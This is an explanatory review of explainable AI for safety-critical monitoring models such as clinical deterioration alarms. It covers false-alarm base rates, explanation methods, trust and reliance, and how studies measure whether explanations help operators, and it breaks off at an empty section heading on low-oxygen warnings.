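# Explainable AI in safety-critical monitoring: trust, transparency and accuracy

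## What monitoring models do and why operators want explanations

A monitoring model is a computer model that reads a continuous stream of data and warns a person of a current or impending hazard. Hospitals run such models on patients' vital signs, air navigation services on aircraft tracks, plant owners on pressures and temperatures, and security teams on network traffic. The operator is the person who receives the warning and decides how to respond, such as a nurse, air traffic controller, plant engineer or security analyst.

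Many of the newer models use machine learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns in past data instead of following rules written by hand. Such a model can predict well even when people cannot follow how it reaches its predictions. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to explain how these models work. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable and relevant information" on how an application reaches its results. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition. Such information is meant to help operators understand the warnings they receive and trust them to the right degree.

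### From sensor to action

In a literature review for the German Aerospace Center, Theis and colleagues describe an automated system as a loop in which sensors record the environment, an algorithm turns the data into a result, and the result becomes a command that changes the environment. In monitoring, a person interprets the result and decides what command to give.

Sensors take readings at intervals. The model turns the latest readings, often with some history, into a score that rises with the estimated risk. Software compares the score with a preset threshold, and if the score reaches it, an alarm sounds or a line lights up on a screen. The operator checks the warning against the patient, the raw trace or a second instrument, then decides whether to act, for example by giving a drug, assigning a new flight level or ordering a shutdown. The effects of that decision show up in the next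 readings.

The threshold sets the operator's workload. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* examined this for NEWS2, a score that British hospitals compute from vital signs. Patients who score at or above the threshold count as predicted events. Two figures describe the resulting workload. The alert rate is the number of alerts per 100 inpatients per day, and the number needed to evaluate is how many flagged patients staff must assess to find one who goes on to have the event. A lower threshold catches more events but usually raises both figures.

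The loop is safety-critical because a missed event can kill or injure someone, and there is little time to correct a mistake. Theis and colleagues describe control centres where teams supervise complex processes under time pressure, and where the supervisor may have been outside the inner control loop for a long time when a problem starts. The events are also rare. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) puts the rate of physiological deterioration at 0.02 per patient-day, or one event in fifty days of care.

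### Why most alarms are false

When events are rare, most alarms can be false even if the model is fairly accurate. Suppose a model monitors 1,000 periods and a true event occurs in 1% of them. Its sensitivity, the share of true events that set off an alarm, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of uneventful periods that set off no alarm, is 90%. The model catches 8 of the 10 events, but it also raises false alarms in 99 of the 990 uneventful periods. The operator gets 107 alarms, and about 7% of them are real.

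In general, with prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the share of alarms that are real is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

This share is the positive predictive value. Its inverse is the number needed to evaluate, which is a little over 13 here. At the hospital rate of 2% per patient-day, the same model would give 16 true alarms and 98 false ones per 1,000 patient-days, so about 14% of alarms would be real.

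The AUC, also known as the C-statistic, is a common summary of a model's accuracy. It is the probability that the model ranks a random true event above a random non-event; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC does not account for how common the event is, Romero-Brufau and colleagues warn that it can mislead a hospital deciding whether to install a score. The scoping review *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* found that most of the studies it covered nevertheless report the AUC as their main measure.

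Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would also miss more events, and it already misses two in the example. If specificity rose to 99% with no loss of sensitivity, false alarms would fall to about 10 and nearly half of all alarms would be real.

The operator therefore has to tell the 8 true alarms from the 99 false ones. Checking every alarm thoroughly, at five minutes each, would take almost nine hours. Dismissing them all would be correct 93% of the time but would miss every event the model caught. An explanation can help her decide which alarms to act on. For example, she can dismiss an alarm in seconds if she sees that it rests on one reading from a sensor that has just come loose, but go to the bedside if it rests on three vital signs drifting together. This only works if the explanations of true and false alarms differ in some way that she can see and check.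 If they are equally convincing for both kinds, the chance that any given alarm is true is still 7% as far as she can tell.

### Kinds of explanation

A black-box model, usually a deep neural network, turns inputs into outputs in a way that people cannot follow. In an interpretable model, the actual steps from input to output are visible. Theis and colleagues give linear regression, logistic regression and decision trees as examples. For a black-box model, engineers can use a separate method after training to explain a prediction, which is called a post hoc explanation.

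A hypothetical patient can show what explanations look like. The model gives her a score of 0.72, above the threshold of 0.60 and the average of 0.10.

- **Feature attribution** gives each input a share of the credit. Her fast breathing adds 0.35 to the average, her falling blood pressure 0.20 and her age 0.07, which brings the total to 0.72.
- **A counterfactual explanation** names a change that would have altered the result. Had she been taking 18 breaths a minute and not 28, the score would have stayed below the threshold.
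- **A similar-case explanation** shows comparable instances. Of the five past patients with the closest readings, four deteriorated within a day.

The two best-known attribution methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP treats the model's output as a sum of contributions, one per input, and calculates each. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the black box near a single prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Critical Decision Systems* (Wiggerthale and Reich, 2024) describes both as model-agnostic, meaning engineers can apply them to any kind of model.

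Attribution shows the operator which readings mattered but little about how the model used them. Sheh and Monteath (2018) stress this difference in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* and ask how far an attribute must move before the decision changes. A counterfactual explanation shows this. Theis and colleagues also found that people understand explanations best when they can compare one result with another. But a counterfactual describes the model, not the patient. A drug that slows a patient's breathing might turn off the alarm without treating the illness.

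A deeper weakness of post hoc explanations is that, as Sheh and Monteath observe, infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computed, and the person reading the screen may be unable to judge it. Even a faithful explanation can be useless, as a printout of every weight in a neural network would be.

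### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Papers on explainable AI often give "trust and transparency" as their purpose. Transparency is how far a system shows its state, reasons and limits to the people who use or inspect it. The phrase "trust and transparency" covers several goals, which belong to different people.

| Goal | Who has it | What the person needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Judging one alarm | Operator | Is this one real? |
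| Choosing an action | Operator | What is going wrong, and where to look or step in? |
| Learning the model's limits | Operator, engineer | In what conditions do its warnings fail? |
| Debugging | Engineer | What in the data or the model produced a wrong score? |
| Accountability after an incident | Manager, regulator | What did the model show, and what did the operator do with it? |
| Adoption | Manager | Will the staff use it? |

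Existing methods serve engineers best. Theis and colleagues read 48 articles closely and concluded that developers want to know how a model works internally and how its inputs relate to its outputs, which is roughly what the methods deliver. Controllers and clinicians want reasons in the terms of their own profession. A doctor, for example, may ask whether a result holds for a particular group of patients. In one project they cite, on autonomous boats, developers and engineers asked about models and training data, the crew wanted to know the vessel's current state, its planned actions and when to take over, and passengers wanted to know that it could detect and avoid other objects.

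Operators need more from an explanation when they are choosing an action than when they are judging an alarm. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of systems that monitor factory workers, finds that SHAP and LIME make sense to data scientists but rarely help people on the factory floor to act. In its example, SHAP identified the angular velocity of a chest sensor and maximum heart rate as a fatigue monitor's main predictors. These may well be the right predictors, but a shift supervisor still has to decide whether to send the worker on a break. Counterfactuals may be more useful. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) favours them for security analysts because they suggest what to investigate next, though the survey also reports that explanations fit badly into analysts' existing tools and slow down live investigations.

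Knowing the model's limits matters to the operator during a shift and to the engineer before it starts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reviews methods for detecting inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. An explanation can help show that an assumption behind the safety case no longer holds, which also gives assessors evidence.

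Managers need explanations both to account for a system's failures and to keep operators using it. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) points out that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort, so they must be able to override the system and explain its failures to tenants or regulators. It adds that operators will disable a system they distrust. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) proposes logging which explanations an analyst opened before acting, as evidence of due diligence. Such a log would not show whether the analyst understood the explanation in the ten seconds she had.

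These goals can conflict. Sheh and Monteath accept that a plausible explanation may serve everyday users better than the true one, whereas fault-finding and compliance require the real decision process. Their everyday example is a service robot that took the long way around a building. It is hard to extend the same reasoning to a nurse judging an alarm, even though this looks like everyday use, because a plausible but false explanation could send the nurse to the wrong patient.

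### Situation awareness

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) bases explanations on what the user needs to know. It adapts Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness from human factors research: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting what will happen next. In SAFE-AI, Level 1 explanations cover what the system did, including its inputs and outputs, and Level 2 explanations cover why. Level 3 explanations cover what the system will do next, what it would do in other circumstances and what change would produce a different result.

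Their worked example is a planetary rover that searches for water. An engineer monitors its health and a scientist monitors its experiments, and each gets different information. The engineer needs to know how much charge the battery holds (level 1), how much power the rover needs to reach the next site (level 2), and whether the charge will cover both the drive and the experiment there (level 3). A skilled engineer might work out the third answer from the first two, but perhaps not in time, so the system should give it to her directly.

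For a hospital alarm, level 1 is the score and the readings behind it, level 2 is an attribution, and level 3 is a counterfactual or a forecast of the score. On this view, an attribution chart alone does not give the nurse the level 3 information she needs to make a decision. However, the framework covers only awareness of the AI's behaviour, and the nurse also needs information about the patient that even a perfect explanation of the model would not provide.

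Sanneman and Shah warn that a busy user may miss an explanation or take in only part of it, and that irrelevant detail can harm the joint performance of person and machine. Extra transparency gives the operator more to read but can also save some calculation. In several studies in military settings, greater transparency improved performance with no significant effect on workload, but Sanneman and Shah call for research in other settings before the finding is generalised. Theis and colleagues advise giving explanations at less busy moments. This suits training and review after the fact but is little help with alarms, which can occur when the operator is busy.

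### Trust that matches reliability

Sanneman and Shah take their account of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and how it extends to machines. In this account, trust is an operator's attitude that the system will help in an uncertain situation where she is vulnerable, while reliance is what she does with the system's output. She may trust an automatic controller but not rely on it because she has no time to engage it, or distrust it but rely on it because she has even less confidence in herself.

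Operators can rely on automation too much or too little, which Lee and See call misuse and disuse. As examples of misuse, they describe an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control as it crashed the aircraft, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Greater trust would have helped in the mills but made things worse on the ship, so Lee and See tell designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

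They describe appropriate trust in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between trust and the system's actual capability. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole. The base-rate example shows why calibration alone is not enough. An operator who has learned that 7% of alarms are real has well-calibrated trust in the alarm system on average, but she can't use that average to judge whether the current alarm is one of the real ones. She needs trust that is specific to the moment, and an explanation of the single alarm might provide it.

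Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information that trust can rest on: the system's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). Most of the explanations described above concern process. Lee and See also recommend giving operators information about performance, such as a plain display of how often past alarms were right and under what conditions.

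Their review gives reasons to expect explanations to affect trust in both good and bad ways. Unpredictable faults damage trust more than larger constant ones, and people keep using faulty automation when they know about the fault beforehand. An explanation that reveals a pattern, such as an alarm that goes off whenever staff turn the patient, could therefore preserve trust in the other alarms. But appearances also affect trust. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures, and an attribution chart is also a detailed picture. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) cites earlier work in which users placed too much trust in models that seemed interpretable but made unreliable predictions. The result can be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced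 UI Security Interfaces*, which studied security analysts, therefore recommends explanations that sometimes make the analyst hesitate.

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. Lee and See call automation trustworthy if it performs efficiently and reliably, and "trustable" if people can come to trust it to the right degree. A more trustworthy system may be less trustable, because reliable performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to understand. Lee and See leave open whether a simpler, less capable system could do better overall. An explanation on the operator's screen can change her trust without changing how trustworthy the system is. It makes the system more trustworthy only if someone uses it to find and repair a fault.

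### Explanation in the service of safety

Wiggerthale and Reich examined how far research on explanation has served safety, by which they mean greater certainty that a critical decision is correct. In July 2024 they searched the IEEE and ACM digital libraries, found 508 publications and kept 84. SHAP appeared in 32 of these and LIME in 18. They conclude that many current applications in critical decision systems focus more on transparency and usability than on safety.

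This is a judgement about the field, not a count. Wiggerthale and Reich searched only two libraries and excluded papers that dealt with trust but not safety, so their 84 papers cannot show how the whole literature divides. Even after this screening, most of the papers pursued user trust at least in part. The others mainly aimed to improve models or to learn about the subject matter. Of the 84, 31 proposed frameworks, 28 proposed methods and 15 were empirical studies.

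Wiggerthale and Reich see value in trust when an operator must react at once, as in defending a network or steering a vehicle remotely, because hesitating over a correct warning delays the response. But they want explanations to do more than build trust, and they group the other uses under reliability, validation and verification. Reliability means using explanations to find bias or weakness and improve the model. Validation tests whether the model works for good reasons in realistic conditions. In one study of automated lane keeping, researchers mapped the parts of the image a neural network relied on, checked that these parts did affect its output, and calculated the car's path so that a person could judge whether it was plausible.

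Verification means trying to prove that a model behaves correctly within set bounds. One group derived a decision tree from a black-box cancer classifier and checked the tree with formal methods. The proof covers the tree, and it applies to the classifier only as far as the tree reproduces the classifier's behaviour.

Wiggerthale and Reich propose a procedure in which developers supply a model and specify the conditions under which it may be used. The operator first checks that the case meets those conditions, then examines the prediction using its explanation, and finally compares it with her own experience. They had not tested the procedure in a real setting when they published it. Making three checks on every alarm would also take time, and they acknowledge that critical systems often require quick decisions. They also acknowledge that many explanations are hard to follow for people who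 do not know machine learning.

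## How trust, reliance and explanations are measured

Researchers can measure whether an explanation helps an operator by asking her, recording what she does or testing what she understands. They can also test the explanation without an operator. These methods often give different answers, and there is little agreement on which to use. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report on a 2025 seminar about this problem, held at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. One participant, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications.

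### Questionnaires about trust

The Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, is the most widely used questionnaire in research on trust in AI. People rate its twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve into one score.

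A single score makes sense only if distrust is the absence of trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To Trust or Distrust AI* with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of an automated car and one of a chatbot, where one worked well and the other failed. The failing car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. If trust and distrust were opposites, their ratings would correlate at close to −1, as Jian and colleagues had found. The correlation was −0.70, and a statistical model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a model with one factor. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report two scores.

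A plant engineer who has never used an alarm system and has no opinion of it may get the same mid-scale trust score as a colleague who trusts the system in normal running but distrusts it during start-up. The difference between them matters in a control room because the colleague is much better placed to judge the system's alarms.

This validation is not conclusive. The two-factor model still missed one of the study's own criteria for a good fit, and Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply answer negatively worded statements differently. The test was also easy, because the scale only had to separate flawless systems from glaring failures. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one. These results don't show whether the scale would separate a model whose alarms are right 7% of the time from one whose alarms are right 14% of the time.

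The Trust in Automation questionnaire, which Moritz Körber published in 2018, has separate statements about the system's competence, its predictability, its developers' intentions and the person's general readiness to trust machines. Respondents also rate whether they trust the system and whether they can rely on it. The separate topics help a researcher see why trust is low. But an operator who agrees that she can rely on a system has still only given an opinion. Most of the other statements concern the grounds for trust, so an average over the whole questionnaire mixes trust with its causes.

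Robert Hoffman and colleagues wrote a set of measures specifically for explainable AI. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies, describes four classes of measure that follow the process of explaining: the quality of the explanation, the user's satisfaction with it, the user's mental model of the system, and the user's performance. Hoffman's group also wrote a trust scale, but Stumpf and colleagues object that it tends to include concepts other than trust. For example, one of its statements concerns how quickly the tool works, and a nurse could agree that a monitor is fast but still doubt its alarms.

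Trust questionnaires can miss users' need for more explanation, as a small study of people who handle medical alarms shows. Sirka Kacafírková, Polak and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy enough?*, evaluated mock-ups of a Belgian system for patients living at home. When a patient's alarm goes off, the system recommends sending an ambulance, a nurse or an informal carer, or dismissing the alarm. Call operators, home nurses and members of an ethics board discussed the system in two group sessions, of seven and six people, and filled in trust scales, including Hoffman's in the second session. Their ratings ranged from neutral to high, but in the interviews they were uncertain about the system and wanted to know how it worked in general, such as how their answers to its questions changed its recommendation. The scales also suggested fairly good explainability, although the mock-ups contained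 none of the usual explanation methods. With only thirteen participants, the study cannot establish how common this mismatch is.

### Whether stated trust predicts reliance

Researchers have often used one word for both trust and reliance, although the two differ. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments that set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and counted how often they followed the machine's prediction. People followed it more often when they were given explanations. Cheng and colleagues showed people the inner workings of a university admissions algorithm and then gave them a questionnaire. People understood the algorithm better but did not trust it more. These results do not contradict each other, because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured trust.

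Confusing trust with reliance matters because stated trust does not seem to predict reliance closely. *Show me the evidence* (2026) measured both in an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking and found a correlation of 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice. People with higher trust also used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29), and one participant gave low trust as the reason they "had to check what it claimed". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports identical figures, apparently from the same experiment, so it does not independently confirm the result. It calls the same trust scale a measure of "subjective reliance", which shows how loosely these terms are used.

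Other recent work finds wider gaps between how people rate a system and how much they rely on it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), ratings mostly matched behaviour, but participants gave one unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials, despite feedback showing that it was often wrong. In the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students doubted the competence of AI systems but relied on them because asking a machine had fewer social drawbacks than asking an expert. Operators have other reasons to follow a system they doubt. For example, a hospital protocol may require a nurse to respond to every alarm.

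None of these participants was monitoring a hazard, so the gap may be larger or smaller in a control room. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that researchers cannot tell from trust ratings whether people rely on a system appropriately. A higher trust score after an explanation is added is therefore weak evidence that operators will follow the model more often, and no evidence that they will do so in the right cases.

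### Counting when people follow the model

To measure reliance directly, researchers usually ask a person to decide alone, show her the model's advice and let her decide again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequence. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the usual measures:

- **Agreement fraction** = final decisions that match the model's / all decisions.
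- **Switch fraction** = decisions the person changed to match the model's / decisions on which they first disagreed.

Both measures show how much the model influenced people's decisions, or seemed to, regardless of whether the model was right. Agreement is the weaker measure because it includes cases in which the person would have made the same decision without the model.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced two ratios in 2023 to deal with this. Both use only cases of initial disagreement.

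- **Relative AI reliance** = of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the model right, the share she corrected.
- **Relative self-reliance** = of the cases in which the person was first right and the model wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

Suppose an operator judges 100 alarms as true or false before seeing a model's advice. She and the model agree on 60, and she leaves those answers alone. On the other 40, the model is right about 30 and she is right about 10. She corrects 21 of those 30 mistakes and keeps 4 of her 10 right answers. Now suppose the designers add an explanation that makes the model's advice more persuasive whether or not it is right.

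| Measure | Without explanation | With persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 87/100 = 0.87 | 95/100 = 0.95 |
| Switch fraction | 27/40 = 0.68 | 35/40 = 0.88 |
| Relative AI reliance | 21/30 = 0.70 | 27/30 = 0.90 |
| Relative self-reliance | 4/10 = 0.40 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Right final answers after disagreement | 25/40 | 29/40 |

Every measure improves except relative self-reliance. The number of right answers goes up because the model was right in three out of four disagreements and she followed it more often. If the model had been wrong in 30 of the 40 disagreements, her right answers would have fallen from 19 to 15 with the same two pairs of ratios. Accuracy was still the most common measure in the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Sixteen reported it, while 10 reported relative AI reliance and 9 reported relative self-reliance.

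*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared example-based explanations with feature-based ones and found something like the persuasive pattern. People who saw examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw only features, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. Both differences had wide intervals. The fall in self-reliance, for instance, could have been anywhere between 1 and 25 percentage points.

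The two ratios leave out cases in which the person and the model start with the same wrong answer. An explanation should help in these cases, since an operator who sees that the model relied on a faulty sensor may reconsider her own judgement. A rival scheme by Cabitza and colleagues includes these cases because it classifies every combination of first judgement, advice and final decision.

The ratios also require a first judgement, made before seeing the alarm. On a hospital ward there may not be one, because the alarm brings the nurse to the patient. A researcher can ask the nurse to assess the patient before showing the alarm, but that changes the task. First judgements are easier to collect in experiments with simulated cases, and one study of drone security alerts, described later, uses both ratios.

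The weight of advice measures how much advice influences a numerical judgement. It is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and their first estimate. If an engineer expects a tank to overflow in 20 minutes, the model predicts 10 and the engineer settles on 14, the weight of advice is 6/10, or 0.6. Like the switch fraction, it does not show whether the influence was good.

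### Telling true alarms from false ones

Researchers can use signal detection theory to tell whether an operator has become better at distinguishing true alarms from false ones or is just acting on more alarms. The theory assumes that true alarms seem more serious to her on average, but that some false alarms seem as serious as some true ones. She therefore sets a cut-off for seriousness and acts on any alarm above it.

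Let *H* be the share of true alarms she acts on and *F* the share of false alarms she acts on. If the impressions follow two normal curves of equal spread, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2.

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The operator's sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it is 0 if she cannot tell the alarms apart. It is different from the model's sensitivity in the earlier base-rate example. The criterion *c* is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a negative value means that she acts readily.

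Take the 107 alarms from that example, of which 8 were true and 99 false, and suppose that an operator works under three conditions.

| Condition | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Persuasive explanation | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Informative explanation | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

With either explanation, she acts on about one more true alarm. She also responds to 19 more false alarms with the persuasive explanation and 15 fewer with the informative one. A researcher who counted only responses to true alarms would rate the two explanations as equally good.

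Acting on more alarms can be the right choice. In this example, the persuasive explanation leads to about 16 wasted trips for each additional true alarm answered, and a hospital may accept many more than that to save a life. But a manager could get the same result by telling staff to respond more often. An explanation can improve on that instruction by raising *d′*.

The same analysis applies to the reliance ratios, with relative AI reliance as *H* and one minus relative self-reliance as *F*. In the example of 40 disagreements, *c* falls from −0.39 to −1.06 when the designers add the persuasive explanation, a large shift towards accepting advice. Sensitivity rises from 0.27 to 0.44, but with only 30 cases of one kind and 10 of the other, chance could easily produce a difference that size.

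In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could explain. The effect of explanations on whether participants followed advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

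Rare events make these measures hard to use at the bedside. With 8 true alarms, one more or fewer response changes *H* by 12.5 percentage points, and if the operator acts on all 8, *z*(*H*) is infinite and the analyst must apply a correction. Researchers can get more true alarms by simulating frequent emergencies. But people who expect more true alarms will act more readily, so a criterion measured in the simulator may not hold on the ward.

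### Testing what the operator understands

An operator may feel that she understands a model but be unable to predict its output. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both perceived and actual understanding, because a person who overestimates her understanding may use the system where she should not. Researchers measure perceived understanding by asking people to rate statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave". They can measure actual understanding through forward simulation, in which they show a person new inputs and ask her what the model will output.

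The choice of cases affects the score. In the base-rate example, the model was silent in 893 of 1,000 periods, so a person who always predicted silence would be right 89% of the time without understanding the model. The test needs a balanced set of cases, or a measure such as *d′* that separates knowledge from a habit of giving one answer.

An explanation can also reveal the answer people are asked to predict. For the hypothetical patient in the previous section, anyone who can add up the attributions can "predict" the model's score of 0.72. It is therefore better to show explanations during practice and remove them for the test. The Dagstuhl participants proposed a task in which people predict how the model will rank patients by urgency while the explanation stays on the screen. If the explanation sets out why the model ranked one patient above another, the task mostly tests whether people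 can read the explanation.

An operator who gets a perfect score for predicting the model's alarms may still not know which of them will be wrong. A researcher interested in appropriate reliance should also ask her to predict the model's errors.

Broader tests examine the operator's mental model, meaning her working picture of the system. Stumpf and colleagues compare a shallow model to a driver's knowledge of how to operate a car, and a deep one to a mechanic's knowledge of how the car works and how to repair it. An operator may need only a shallow model, so the questions should depend on her job. In one established method, the situation awareness global assessment technique, researchers freeze a simulation, blank the screens and question the operator. With a patient monitor, they might ask which readings had changed, why the alarm went off and what the AI model would do if the patient's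 breathing slowed. These questions correspond to the three levels of situation awareness in Sanneman and Shah's framework. The method measures what the operator knows at that moment, but it can only be used in a simulator.

### Testing the explanation itself

Stumpf and colleagues argue that researchers should check an explanation technically before showing it to users. The main test of faithfulness for feature attribution is deletion, in which the researcher masks the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and runs the model again. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change substantially, and more than it does after masking random inputs. For the same hypothetical patient, replacing her fast breathing with a normal rate should lower the score substantially. If the score stays near 0.72, the model was not relying on her breathing the way the attribution suggested.

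The reverse test keeps the highest-ranked inputs and masks the rest. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction then stays about the same, and comprehensive if removing the highest-ranked inputs changes it substantially. An attribution can pass one test and fail the other. For example, when two inputs carry the same information, such as pulse rate from two sensors, either may be sufficient alone, but removing just one changes the prediction little.

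Some critics think such tests miss a more basic problem. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that a completely faithful account of a black-box model would be the model itself, which would then no longer be a black box. They conclude that any separate explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Their argument rules out a perfectly faithful separate explanation, but explanations can still be more or less faithful, and a deletion test can still expose one that is badly wrong. At Dagstuhl, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI instead described explanations as arguments for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect how the model reached it. Such explanations need other tests, such as whether their facts are true and their reasoning is sound.

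The second technical property is stability, which means that similar inputs with the same output should have similar explanations. To test this, an engineer can change a blood pressure reading by less than the sensor's error, recompute the attribution and check whether the ranking of inputs has changed. An unstable explanation will confuse an operator who watches it update every few seconds. But stability is not evidence of faithfulness, since a method that always ranked breathing first would be perfectly stable and often wrong. If the model itself is erratic, a faithful explanation will be erratic too.

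Engineers can also apply two methods to the same prediction and compare the results, for example by counting how many inputs both methods rank in their top five. SHAP and LIME may disagree because one of them is inaccurate or because they measure slightly different things. Agreement is only weak evidence that the explanations are accurate, since two methods can share a flaw. Clinicians who see conflicting explanations also have to work out why they differ, but with less time, as the section on sepsis alerts describes.

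Monitoring data make all of these tests harder, because the inputs are readings in a sequence:

- **Neighbouring readings carry much the same information.** If a monitor records blood pressure every second, deleting one reading has almost no effect, even if blood pressure decides the prediction. The engineer has to delete a longer stretch.
- **Something has to fill the gap.** Zeros in a heart trace look like a cardiac arrest, and a flat line at the average looks like a disconnected sensor. A large change in output may then reflect the model's reaction to an unnatural input.
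- **The evidence may lie in a pattern.** A slow fall, a rhythm or a delay between two signals does not belong to any single reading, so an attribution that scores each moment separately can miss it.
- **Small shifts in time can look like instability.** If the same waveform arrives half a second later, a comparison moment by moment may find two very different explanations, although an operator would see them as the same.

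Researchers can reduce these problems by deleting whole episodes, filling gaps with plausible readings from similar patients and aligning waveforms before comparing them. Each choice can change the result, so a faithfulness score for a time-series model means little unless researchers describe how they deleted the data.

### The missing control arm

The most commonly missing control is a group that sees the model's output without the explanation. Many studies compare operators who have a model with explanations to operators who have no model. That comparison can show that the model and explanations together help, but not whether the explanations contributed to the benefit.

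Suppose nurses working alone recognise 60% of deteriorating patients, and nurses with a risk score and an explanation recognise 75%. The gain of 15 points has two parts:

(score and explanation − no AI) = (score alone − no AI) + (score and explanation − score alone).

Only the second part is due to the explanation, and the study did not measure it. If nurses would have recognised 70% with the score alone, the explanation added 5 points. If they would have recognised 75%, it added nothing, and if they would have recognised 78%, it lowered recognition by 3 points. All three possibilities fit the published result. Questionnaires have the same problem. The Belgian call operators and nurses gave neutral to high trust ratings to a system with no explanation method. If the mock-ups had included one, a study without a no-explanation control could easily have attributed those ratings to it.

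Another group of operators could see a sham explanation, such as a chart with its contributions shuffled among the inputs. If they respond to it as others do to the real chart, they are responding to the chart's appearance rather than its content. This is worth checking because Lee and See found that detailed pictures made pilots more inclined to follow an aid blindly.

Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar designed, but did not run, an experiment on intensive care that Stumpf and colleagues describe as an example for others to adapt. In it, a nurse must decide which of ten patients should get the one free bed. She first chooses alone, then sees the model's urgency ranking and chooses again. A control group of nurses sees only the ranking. A second group also sees counterfactual explanations, and a third sees feature attributions that compare one patient with another. The researchers record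 whether each nurse chose the right patient and how far she moved towards the model's advice, and they report results separately for right and wrong recommendations. The nurses then complete questionnaires on trust, perceived understanding and workload.

The design also calls for real nurses, whereas 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers. Seven of the experiments used a simulated AI, and most measured isolated decisions, although an operator works with the same alarm system for months and adjusts to its track record.

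The model in the Dagstuhl design gives the right recommendation in 80% of cases, which does not suit a study of alarms. The Dagstuhl participants feared that a lower rate might unrealistically bias nurses against the AI, but a much lower rate can be realistic for a monitoring model. In the base-rate example, 93% of alarms were false. An experiment in which the model is usually right mostly tests whether people will accept good advice. An operator who sees mostly false alarms already expects the next one to be false, and an explanation has to help her notice when an alarm is real.

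## Low-oxygen warnings during surgery

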